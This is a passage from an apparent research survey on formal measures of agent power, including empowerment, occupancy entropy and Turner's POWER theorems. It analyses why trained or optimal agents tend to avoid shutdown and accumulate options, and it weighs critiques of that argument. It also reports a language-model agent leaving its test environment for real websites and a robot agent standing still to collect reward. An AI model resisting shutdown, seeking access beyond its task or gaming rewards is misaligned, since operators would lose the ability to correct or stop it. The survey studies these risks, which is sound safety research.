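The simulations covered four systems, none of which had a goal. A particle in a box moved to the centre. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it there, the position from which the pole could most easily move to any other angle. In a puzzle modelled on tests of tool use in animals, a large disc knocked a smaller one into a narrow tube and freed a third disc that had been stuck inside. In the fourth system, two discs in separate compartments pulled on opposite ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach. These behaviours appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own dynamics and the horizon τ was long enough, for example longer than the pole took to swing through half a circle.

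However, the formula as written may not produce these behaviours. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, points out that the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, and that with Gaussian noise each step's entropy depends only on the size of the noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, the total entropy is too, and the force is zero. For example, a walker on an open plain who steps left or right on a coin toss has 1,024 equally likely ten-step paths, wherever the walker starts. By this argument, the force can't explain the particle or the pole.

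Walls that absorb the particle would make the entropy depend on its position, but then the walls would cause the behaviour, and Kappen notes that collisions with the walls in the original simulations were elastic. His argument also doesn't hold if part of the system is hidden. This exception might explain the results on the two puzzles, though Wissner-Gross and Freer don't mention that their results require a hidden part. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, writes that he had published the main relations a decade earlier, and calls the claim about maximising the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

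Kappen's objection doesn't carry over to empowerment, which subtracts the variety that comes from chance and keeps only what comes from the agent's choices.

### Occupying as many futures as possible

The maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for the variety of what it actually does. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state as

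V(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( α·H(A | sₜ) + β·H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

The first entropy, weighted by α, measures how widely the agent spreads its actions. The second, weighted by β, measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted. Empowerment subtracts the second entropy, but here a designer can leave it out by setting β = 0, or reward it.

They prove that this is the only measure of occupancy that gives more credit to rarer paths, changes smoothly, and adds up over the parts of a path. Rewarding the agent by this measure also gives it what they call a survival instinct. With β = 0, an agent that can always choose freely among nine moves earns ln 9 ≈ 2.2 per step, or a discounted total of about 220 if γ = 0.99. A dead agent has only one move, so it earns nothing.

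An agent rewarded for keeping its options open, called an occupancy agent, does not simply act at random. In one test, agents lived in a grid of four rooms with a little food in the corner of each. They lost one unit of energy per step and died at zero. The occupancy agent visited all four rooms, but when its energy was low it went to the food with almost no variation in its path. A random walker starved early. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time. The researchers had added enough randomness to this agent's behavior to match its survival to the occupancy agent's, so survival alone does not explain why the two moved differently.

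*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) attributes the agent's apparent purpose to its long horizon, which keeps it from just maximizing entropy at each step.

In another test, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. The mouse learned to lead the cat around an obstacle and then take the food, circling in either direction about equally often. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. In the cart-and-pole test, where the agent failed if the pole tipped past 36 degrees, the occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side, while the survival agent held it nearly upright. A simulated four-legged robot trained with no task reward learned to walk, jump and spin, and walked straight to food when it might otherwise starve.

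Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also ran agents that maximised empowerment. In the grid, the empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, it kept the pole upright, much like the survival agent. Empowerment doesn't reward an agent for using its options, so once the agent finds the place with the most options, it stays there.

Rewarding unpredictability (β > 0) has its own risks. Agents with a higher β spent more time in a room that moved them at random whatever they did. More far-sighted agents spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably get food. When an agent controlled a cart whose controls sometimes failed in one half of the track, a higher β also drew the agent to that half, which shortened its life considerably for some settings.

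### Entropy as a count of safe actions

Massiani and colleagues connect this work to the viable set. Their agent maximises

expected return + α · E[ Σₜ γᵗ H(π(· | sₜ)) ]

over policies that never fail. The weight α is again called the temperature. Without a task reward, this is the maximum occupancy principle with β = 0 and a failure set added.

A safe policy's entropy in a state is at most ln Λ, which is why the agent in the cliff grid kept away from the edge. Squares next to the cliff are worth less, so the policy moves into them less often from the surrounding squares. That uneven choice lowers the policy's entropy in the surrounding squares too, and the effect weakens with distance from the cliff. The agent doesn't rule out moving towards the cliff, because ruling it out would immediately lower its entropy.

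Massiani and colleagues point out that rewarding ln Λ itself would ignore where the viable actions lead. An agent would get the full reward just for being in the room with three doors onto a narrow ledge. With the entropy bonus, it gets the full reward in the room only if it uses all the doors, and it then loses entropy on the ledge.

The bonus still depends on the agent's actions, not their outcomes, so the agent can earn the maximum of ln 4 at every step in the target column of the grid, even though none of its actions there move it. This is why, with no task reward, an agent that starts on the right heads for the target. Its empowerment there is zero, so an agent maximising empowerment would avoid the target as it would avoid death.

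### Why a fixed penalty stops working

The algorithm can't search only among safe policies without being given the viable set, so Massiani and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty, p, for failing. Without the entropy bonus, a large enough finite penalty makes the best policy safe. With the bonus, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's value, so every action has some chance of being chosen.

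Suppose two moves are equally good except that one incurs a penalty of 20. An agent with temperature α chooses the penalised move exp(−20/α) times as often as the other. This ratio is about two in a billion for α = 1, 14% for α = 10 and 82% for α = 100. Raising the temperature increases the reward for entropy but not the penalty, so any fixed penalty becomes negligible at a high enough temperature.

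In the version of the cliff grid without a fence, the problem is worse because the agent keeps earning entropy after it falls. The cliff, like the target, is a trap where all four actions do nothing. The agent receives the penalty once and then earns ln 4 per step forever, which is more than a safe policy can earn on a square next to the edge. The occupancy agents avoided death because it left them only one action, so they would lose that incentive if the designer modelled failure as a state with four useless actions.

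Raising the penalty along with the temperature corrects this. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty brings the probability of every unsafe action below any chosen positive limit. They also prove that beyond some finite penalty the *most likely* action in each viable state is safe, so a designer can train the random policy and then deploy one that always takes its most likely action. Ending the episode at failure also helps, because it cuts off all later entropy, which acts as an extra penalty that grows automatically with the temperature.

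### The pendulum and the hopper

They tested this on two standard simulations that end an episode at failure. In the first, the agent controls a pendulum that starts upright, and it earns more reward the closer the pendulum is to an angle of 40 degrees. The motor is too weak to hold the pendulum there, and tilting to 90 degrees or beyond counts as failure. All the agents tilted the pendulum towards the target but stopped short of it. Those trained at higher temperatures kept it closer to upright, which earned less reward but left more room to recover.

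The second simulation is of a one-legged robot, the hopper, that earns rewards for hopping forwards and staying in a healthy, upright posture. The researchers trained the agents in both simulations without noise and then added random errors to their actions. The pendulum's motor has a range of −2 to 2, and the hopper's motors have a range of −1 to 1. The table shows how often the agents avoided failure, averaged over 25 training runs.

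| Temperature | Pendulum, errors up to 1 | Pendulum, errors up to 2 | Hopper, no errors | Hopper, errors up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% |

The gains are large, especially for the pendulum, where errors of up to 2 can be as strong as the motor's strongest action. The hopper's results varied a lot between training runs. At high temperatures, some runs produced a slow hop, and others produced a robot that stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy. Standing still is probably the most robust behavior for a one-legged robot, but it fails at the task.

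Massiani and colleagues found in experiments that higher temperatures make an agent robust, but they leave the proof to later work. They tested this only against errors in the agent's own actions, not against other kinds of disturbance, such as a person walking into the robot's path.

### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

The methods used for mazes don't work for an agent that browses the internet, because nobody can list all the web pages it might reach. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead estimate empowerment from records of what agents did. They measure empowerment but don't reward the agents for it.

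Their quantity, *effective empowerment*, is the information that the agent's action carries about a later state, which they pick a random number of steps ahead. Each observed outcome contributes

log₂ [ P(later state | state, action) / P(later state | state) ].

If typing a password makes an admin page four times as likely to appear later, that outcome contributes 2 bits. This measures the influence the agent exerts under its own policy, rather than the maximum over ways of acting, as in Klyubin and colleagues' definition. An agent that always did the same thing in a given state would therefore score zero, however many options it had. The prompts give the agents varied goals, which keeps their actions varied.

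The estimator, EELMA, works in three steps:

1. A language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" end up close together.
2. Two small networks learn to pick out the true later observation from a set that includes observations from other runs. They learn to do this once from the current observation alone and once from the observation and the action together.
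3. The difference between the two scores, averaged over the data, estimates how much the action added.

In small text games where Song and colleagues could also calculate the true values directly, the estimates ranked states similarly, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When the researchers reworded the observations in a grid game, direct counting was off by 0.30 bits and EELMA by 0.05 bits.

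The next test of the method used WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing agents, and four models that newer ones have since overtaken: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. In three of the four domains, empowerment correlated strongly with performance (0.83 to 0.94). The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, possibly because reasoning about prices was harder than getting to the right page. Across all models and domains, the correlation was only 0.39, though still higher than for simpler measures such as the number of different pages visited.

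Performance here means discounted reward, which favours quick success. On the imitation Reddit site, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o 14%, but o3 took more steps. Its estimated empowerment was 0.39 bits, against 0.71 for GPT-4o. If performance meant success rate alone, empowerment would rank these two agents in the wrong order.

Two failures are more worrying for using the score to measure ability. Qwen scored well on Reddit while doing badly at the tasks, because in about 40% of its runs it left the test environment for outside websites, including the real Reddit. In a customer-service test where every model failed almost all the tasks, the smallest models scored highest. They made up many different invalid commands, and each produced a different error message.

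To see which actions raise empowerment most, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's admin site. The agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in, which GPT-4o managed in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (True values can't be negative, so the negative score reflects error in the estimator.) The difference was clearest for passwords. It was not statistically significant for usernames, because the agent rarely typed a wrong one.

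This is a promising way to flag moments when an agent gains access to something, without listing those moments in advance. But the task required logging in, and a stolen password would open the same pages, so the score can't be used to distinguish an authorised login from a break-in. Song and colleagues also say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

### Sharing the world with others

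In the experiments that rewarded agents for their options, failure meant that the agent itself fell over, starved or got eaten. The results are good evidence that such rewards can produce self-preservation and, in Massiani and colleagues' tests, resistance to noise. They are not evidence that anyone nearby is safer, because an agent can do well by its own measure at another's expense, as the mouse does when it tricks the cat and leaves it hungry.

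Salge and colleagues report work by Philippe Capdepuy on several agents that each maximise their own empowerment. In some settings all the agents end up with high empowerment, but in others one can gain only if another loses. Suppose two robots share a lobby with four locked rooms and a single key. The robot with the key can reach five places, which gives it 2.32 bits of empowerment. The other can reach only one place and has zero bits, so both robots have the same reason to take the key and keep it.

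An off switch creates a similar conflict because a robot that has been switched off has no empowerment. The drive that keeps it away from a cliff therefore also gives it a reason to avoid its operators. Wissner-Gross and Freer described agents driven by causal entropic forces as "competing to consume future histories", and Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* presented their theory as an account of how a world-dominating AI might arise. Given Kappen's objection, the physics is a weak basis for that forecast, but the incentive to avoid shutdown doesn't depend on the physics. Results about POWER make this incentive precise for agents with ordinary goals. Some researchers have an AI increase a human's empowerment instead of its own.

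One experiment seems to show an agent giving up some of its own freedom for another's sake. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an occupancy agent in a grid with a pet that wandered at random and a fence that the agent could open or close with a lever. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time and the pet mostly stayed on its own side. With β = 1, the agent left the fence open almost all the time, even though using the lever less reduced the variety of its own actions. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism.

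But the agent earns the extra reward because the pet moves unpredictably. Unpredictability also drew the occupancy agents to the room that moved them at random. If the pet always walked the same route, it would add nothing to the reward, and the agent would have no more reason to open the fence than to keep it shut.

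## Power as the average value an agent could attain

An agent with an ordinary goal may keep its options open even if nobody rewards it for doing so. A delivery robot, for example, can't deliver parcels after somebody switches it off. Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence* thesis holds more generally that survival, resources and a few other things would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues look for conditions under which they can prove a similar claim.

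They start from a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and use the optimal value V_R(s) to measure this ability for each reward function R. Averaging it over many reward functions gives, after two adjustments,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_(R∼D) [ V_R(s) − R(s) ].

D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and E is the average over D. The agent follows the best policy for each reward function, so POWER describes an agent that knows its goal and pursues it perfectly. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't change. Returns can grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average reward per step, with more weight on earlier steps.

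Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent with no choices has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can move to any one of n states and stay there has a POWER of n/(n + 1), the average of the highest of n rewards. POWER is 2/3 with two states, 3/4 with three and 0.99 with 99, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

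One action *seeks* more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes a clown who steals millions from organised crime and then burns the money. Stealing the money seeks POWER and burning it loses POWER, so there is no single answer to whether the clown gained power. POWER also depends on the discount factor γ. If two flatmates agree that one will pick today's ice cream shop and the other next year's home, picking the shop gives more POWER when γ is near 0, and picking the home gives more when γ is near 1.

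Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because POWER doesn't need an arbitrary horizon. In one of their small environments, POWER converges to a long-run value, but empowerment never does because it depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

### Two rooms and an off switch

In their main example, an agent makes one irreversible choice to enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Beyond the entrance, each room has an upper and a lower place. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either place or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower place but must leave the upper one after one step. Shutdown is a single, permanent state.

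With random rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER values are:

| Where the agent is | POWER | When γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Left-hand room, lower place | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Right-hand room, lower place | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The left-hand room scores lower than the right-hand room because, when its upper place has the better reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step.

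If only the long-run average reward counts, going right is optimal for about 47% of these random reward functions, going left for 29%, and shutting down for 24%.

### What "most" means

POWER depends on the distribution D. If the only goal in D is to be in the shutdown state, shutdown has the highest POWER. The theorems therefore need a definition of "most reward functions" that doesn't depend on a particular D.

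Turner and colleagues define the *orbit* of a reward function as the set of reward functions produced by reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. "Most reward functions favour right over left" means that in every orbit, at least as many members favour right as favour left. They define "most" for distributions over reward functions in the same way.

The claim holds for the two rooms because swapping their rewards place by place turns every reward function that favours going left into one that favours going right. For example, a reward function that gives 1 to both places on the left and 0 elsewhere favours left, and its swapped version favours right. But some reward functions favour right both before and after the swap. If the upper left place is worth 1, the upper right place 0.8, and everything else 0, the agent averages 0.5 per step on the left and 0.8 on the right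 in the long run, so it should go right. After the swap, it averages 0.4 on the left and 1 on the right, so it should still go right. In every orbit, therefore, at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left, and in some orbits more do.

This sense of "most" is weaker than the everyday one because "at least as many" allows a tie. The count also gives every shuffle the same weight, although designers are much more likely to write some reward functions than others. Each result compares only two alternatives. The reward functions that favour right over left need not be the ones that favour left over shutdown, so the theorems don't show that the whole ranking holds for most reward functions.

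### When having more options wins

The theorems compare sets of possible futures. A future here is a record of how often the agent would visit each state under some policy, with later visits discounted. Set A contains a *copy* of set B if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future in B into a future in A.

If the futures from state s contain a copy of the futures from state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. The copy can leave out futures that are not the single best one for any reward function, such as moving back and forth forever in the right-hand room.

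If the futures that start with action a contain a copy of those that start with action a′, then a is optimal at least as often as a′. This holds only if the agent has no third action that leads to the same places. If the agent also can't return to its starting point after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues suggest that this is why optimal policies would tend not to break a vase straight away, since breaking it leaves fewer futures available.

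Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, so the paper also proves a version of the theorem for γ = 1. Only the long-run average reward matters in that case, so the theorem compares the cycles that the agent can settle into and ignores how it gets there. If one set of cycles contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the agent's remaining options, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. They therefore tend not to stay in any one particular state forever. Shutdown is usually modelled as a single state that the agent can't leave, so optimal policies tend to avoid it.

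In Pac-Man, for example, if a ghost is waiting on the left, going left leads to a single game-over screen, while the other directions keep thousands of cycles available. Most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

An action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal for more reward functions. In another small environment from the paper, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north-east is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions, because north is a detour for most goals.

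POWER is also calculated as if the agent knew the best policy, which it may not. There is a policy under which any reader picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore sketch a version based on the best policy the agent knows, so that an agent can gain power just by learning. In their example, an agent could end up in any of five final states, but two of them can each be reached only by a single action among an astronomical number of others. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it can find three of the final states, and 5/6 once it can find all five.

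### Agents that do not optimise

Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument also holds for non-optimal agents, as long as their decision procedure is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end with death at the ghost, with an apple or with a cherry. If death has a utility of 10, one fruit 5 and the other 0, an agent that maximises utility goes to the ghost. Swapping death's utility with the apple's sends the agent to the apple, and swapping it with the cherry's sends it to the cherry. Each utility function that favours death therefore has two shuffled versions that favour survival.

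In general, suppose every setting that makes the agent choose from a set A has n shuffled versions that make it choose from a set B, and no two settings share a version. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. This is more informative than the earlier "at least as many" because it quantifies the tendency.

The settings can be utilities, training rewards or anything else that designers could shuffle. Turner and Tadepalli's examples include an agent with a dial from 1 to 6 that chooses death only at 1, and an agent that picks an ending at random and survives two times out of three. The random agent has no preferences and tends to survive only because more of the endings involve survival, so "tend to seek power" can describe an agent without implying much about its motives. A "stubborn" agent that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't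 apply to it.

They also apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player starts with five possible actions. If the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions lead it to choose one of the other four actions as lead it to move down.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because a useful method can produce many different behaviours. If they are right, which is plausible, the flexibility that designers want would also increase the share of settings under which an agent keeps its options open.

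### Goals that fit the training

Designers train an agent rather than choose its goals by shuffling rewards, and the training should rule out many bad goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the results about power still apply after training.

The *training-compatible goal set* contains all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Training provides no way to distinguish between these functions. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

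Now suppose a trained agent is in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Training provided no rewards for the states here, so shuffling their rewards produces another goal that fits the training just as well. The proof then has three steps:

1. Take any goal that makes shutdown optimal.
2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state that the agent can reach and keep returning to.
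3. Compare the returns. Shutdown pays only once in this model, while the other state pays on every visit. If the discounted number of visits is greater than 1, the agent now does better by carrying on.

If n states meet this condition, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so at least about n/(n + 1) of goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 99% when n = 99. More states qualify when the agent is more far-sighted. When γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. When γ = 0.99, the limit rises to 459 steps.

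Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They also assume that the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training and that no reward is negative. If every step had a negative reward, as in the cliff grid, the agent could prefer to end the episode. It also matters that shutdown is rewarded only once. If it were rewarded at every step, as in the two-room example, a single swap would not always be enough.

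The most doubtful assumption is that training picks goals at random. Without it, the theorem still shows that many goals fit the training and favour avoiding shutdown, but not that the agent will probably learn one of them.

### Turner's later reservations

Turner has since criticized this work. In May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that the post's narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thinks it gives an unrealistic picture of reward. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the trained network will pursue reward in new situations. A later version of the 2021 paper also has a footnote on this, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*. According to the footnote, the paper assumes that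 reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, which is sometimes roughly true, as in chess with a reward for winning, and sometimes not.

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, criticises counting arguments more generally. He repeats an objection from other researchers about a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Nearly all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers for other pairs, so counting functions would lead one to expect the network to fail on new sums. But trained networks can get new sums right, because training favours some solutions so strongly that their rarity hardly matters.

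This is a serious problem for any inference from "most compatible goals" to "the goal this agent will probably have". It doesn't affect the theorems about optimal policies, which aren't about training. It also doesn't show that training favours safe goals, only that counting goals can't settle whether it does. Turner still worries about systems that people deliberately turn into agents and direct towards large projects.

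### Avoiding shutdown is not taking over

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks whether the theorems support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. He separates three increasingly strong claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve many goals, and the second is that many agents would pursue it. The third, which the argument for catastrophe requires, is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

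Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without destroying every rival.

Thorstad objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which is different from taking over. An agent might stay switched on because it wants to help people or save the whales. Its POWER would be high in either case, since POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve goals. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They write that they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers others.

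Avoiding shutdown is dangerous even when an agent has no aim of taking over. Operators rely on switching an agent off when its goals turn out to be wrong. They can correct a slightly wrong goal if the agent allows this, but if it resists, the damage may continue. AUP therefore penalises an agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them.

The stronger claim also has some support in special cases. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power often doesn't rank an agent's options at all, but argues that convergence results are more likely to predict behaviour when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power. The paper doesn't try to defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and I think Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish it. But where the theorems' assumptions are realistic, they give a reason to plan for agents that resist shutdown.

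### Dreamland

Thorstad also argues that, if the counting argument worked, the problem would be easy to fix. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent could move from any of these states to any other in one step, but it could never leave the network.

If Dreamland is large enough, its futures contain a copy of the futures in either room, so the theorem implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal. For example, if Dreamland has 100 states, the right-hand room has two places, and rewards are random, the best long-run reward is in Dreamland for 100/102 of reward functions, or about 98%.

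A defender of the theorems could accept this conclusion, but then the danger is easy to remove. The defender could instead argue that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as nearly identical and value them about the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If a hundred states can count as one, we can't infer much about whether an agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

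I think the best reply is to count the differences that goals are likely to be about, instead of raw states. An agent that makes paperclips or protects whales can affect paperclips or whales while it is running in the world, but not by counting sheep in Dreamland. Dreamland would then be as unattractive as shutdown, for the same reason. This reply preserves the conclusion that many agents would avoid shutdown, but it assumes something about what goals are like, which the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary.

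Dreamland may also be hard to build. In the model, nobody can interrupt an agent that has entered it. But a real computer running Dreamland needs electricity, so an agent that valued its dreams would have a reason to protect its power supply.

The entropy bonus in the cliff grid had the same weakness. Worthless options can inflate any measure that ignores whether the differences between options matter.

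### What shuffled rewards say about a real agent

Thorstad calls his third objection the "motivational inertness" of permuted rewards. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, both places in the left-hand room at 2, and both places in the right-hand room at 1. It will shut down. Most shuffles of these numbers would make it do something else, but the agent acts only on the values it has.

The shuffles would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, which Thorstad doubts. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those two values swapped is possible, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more shuffles that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. He expects that a superintelligent agent with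 reasonable but imperfect training would similarly learn that shutting down is better than harming humanity.

Krakovna and Kramar's result is the most direct reply. Training constrains an agent's values only in the situations it covers, so for new situations, some of the shuffled versions are goals the agent could have learned. This makes them relevant, but it doesn't make them equally likely, and the objection about addition applies again. For example, an agent that has learned not to rob people in a thousand settings may well not rob them in a new one.

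*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) replies, without relying on counting, that an agent with broad misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. This would be a mechanism that favours dangerous goals, which counting shuffles does not provide. But it only explains how such goals could persist once an agent has them, so the paper needs a separate argument that they are likely to arise.

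Thorstad relies partly on the moral understanding of language models. He asked GPT-4o, now well behind the best models, to suppose that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. This is good evidence that a model can recognise an obviously terrible plan, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do if someone tried to switch it off in the middle of a long task.

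Turner and colleagues concede part of the objection, writing that without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under the theorems' conditions, but that designers usually try to specify a good one. The theorems are therefore best read as a default expectation for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals. Evidence about the agent's training or behaviour should be able to raise or lower that expectation.

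### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, which Thorstad disputes, and asks what follows. His imaginary superintelligence, Sia, assigns a utility to every way the world might turn out. These utilities are independent of one another, have the same expected value, and are each as likely to be above that value by any given amount as below it. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

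For a one-off decision, Gallow proves that Sia is as likely to prefer any act A to another act B as B to A, however the decision is set up. This does not contradict the theorems about POWER, because going right in the example with the two rooms is not a one-off decision. The agent can still choose where to stay afterwards, and the better of two random outcomes is usually better than average, whereas a single random outcome is as likely to be good as bad.

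Even random desires create some biases, and Gallow finds three.

Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over many possible outcomes, so the good and bad ones partly cancel out. Such an act is seldom the best available, though it is seldom the worst either. If the random numbers follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

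√( Σ P(W)² ),

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to outcome W. This is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for two equally likely ones and 0.5 for four. In an illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, so the bias can be quite mild. In a decision with n acts whose outcomes are all distinct, she chooses each one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

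Sia also tends to preserve her present desires, as Bostrom expected, and to choose acts that give her more choices later. This last bias resembles the results about POWER. Gallow explains that an early act that leads to more choices is part of more plans, so a randomly chosen favourite plan is more likely to include it. But such plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them, and he doesn't know which effect will be stronger in a given decision.

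Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, technology or resources. If Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life. Thorstad also cites his argument that disempowering humans could close off options, for instance by leaving Sia with fewer agents to interact with.

Gallow warns against inferring that agents will pursue something just because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, since he would rather have the time it would take. Similarly, if Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

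He also criticises formal work, including that of Turner and colleagues, for leaving out details an agent might care about, such as how it reached an outcome. For example, an agent that values calculating the digits of π might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to turn humanity into raw materials.

One reply is that the bias towards having more choices can become very large. If Sia can accept one random outcome or keep n others available and later pick the best, the single outcome is better than all the others with probability 1/(n + 1). This is a third when n = 2 but only about 1% when n = 100. This calculation assumes she can reliably get whichever outcome she picks. If her later choices had uncertain results, Gallow's bias against leaving things to chance would reduce the advantage of keeping more options.

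The strength of the bias therefore depends on how well the agent can control what happens, as well as on how many outcomes are possible. A more capable agent could probably reach more outcomes and better control which one occurs. If so, even random desires would give it a stronger tendency to keep its options open. This tendency doesn't necessarily make disempowering people its best plan, because it may have easier ways to keep those options, and its desires may not require many of them.

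## One decision scored by every measure

The measures described so far come from different fields, and their inventors tested them in different environments, so the experiments don't show clearly where the measures disagree. The invented decision below is small enough to score by hand, which makes the disagreements easier to see.

A warehouse robot starts in state S with three choices. It can do nothing and carry on working in the three rooms it already uses, take a master key that gives it access to three more rooms, or accept shutdown, which its operators have offered but won't impose. The nine states are S, the familiar rooms K1 to K3, the new rooms G1 to G3, O (switched off) and X (crashed).

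| State | What the robot's actions do |
|---|---|
| S | go to K1 (do nothing), G1 (gain access) or O (accept shutdown) |
| K1, K2, K3 | go to K1, K2 or K3, or stay put |
| G1, G2, G3 | stay, go to the next G room in a ring, go to K1, or crash into X |
| O, X | four actions, none of which changes anything |

Every action works as intended. The robot can never return to S, so this is its only chance to take the key or shut down.

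### The scores

| Measure | Do nothing (K1) | Gain access (G1) | Accept shutdown (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Λ, only X is a failure | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Λ, X and O are failures | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| POWER, γ near 1 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| Two-step empowerment | 1.58 bits | 2.81 bits | 0 bits |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0 | 0 | 3/9 |
| AUP penalty | 0 | 4/9 | 4/9 |

Λ counts the safe actions. All four actions are safe in K1, though two of them do the same thing. In G1, one of the four causes a crash.

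If rewards are independent and random between 0 and 1, a far-sighted robot that can reach k states and stay in any of them has a POWER of k/(k + 1). The robot can reach three states from K1, seven from G1 (including X and the K rooms) and one from O. It can reach each of these states within two steps, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 3 at K1, log₂ 7 at G1 and log₂ 1 at O.

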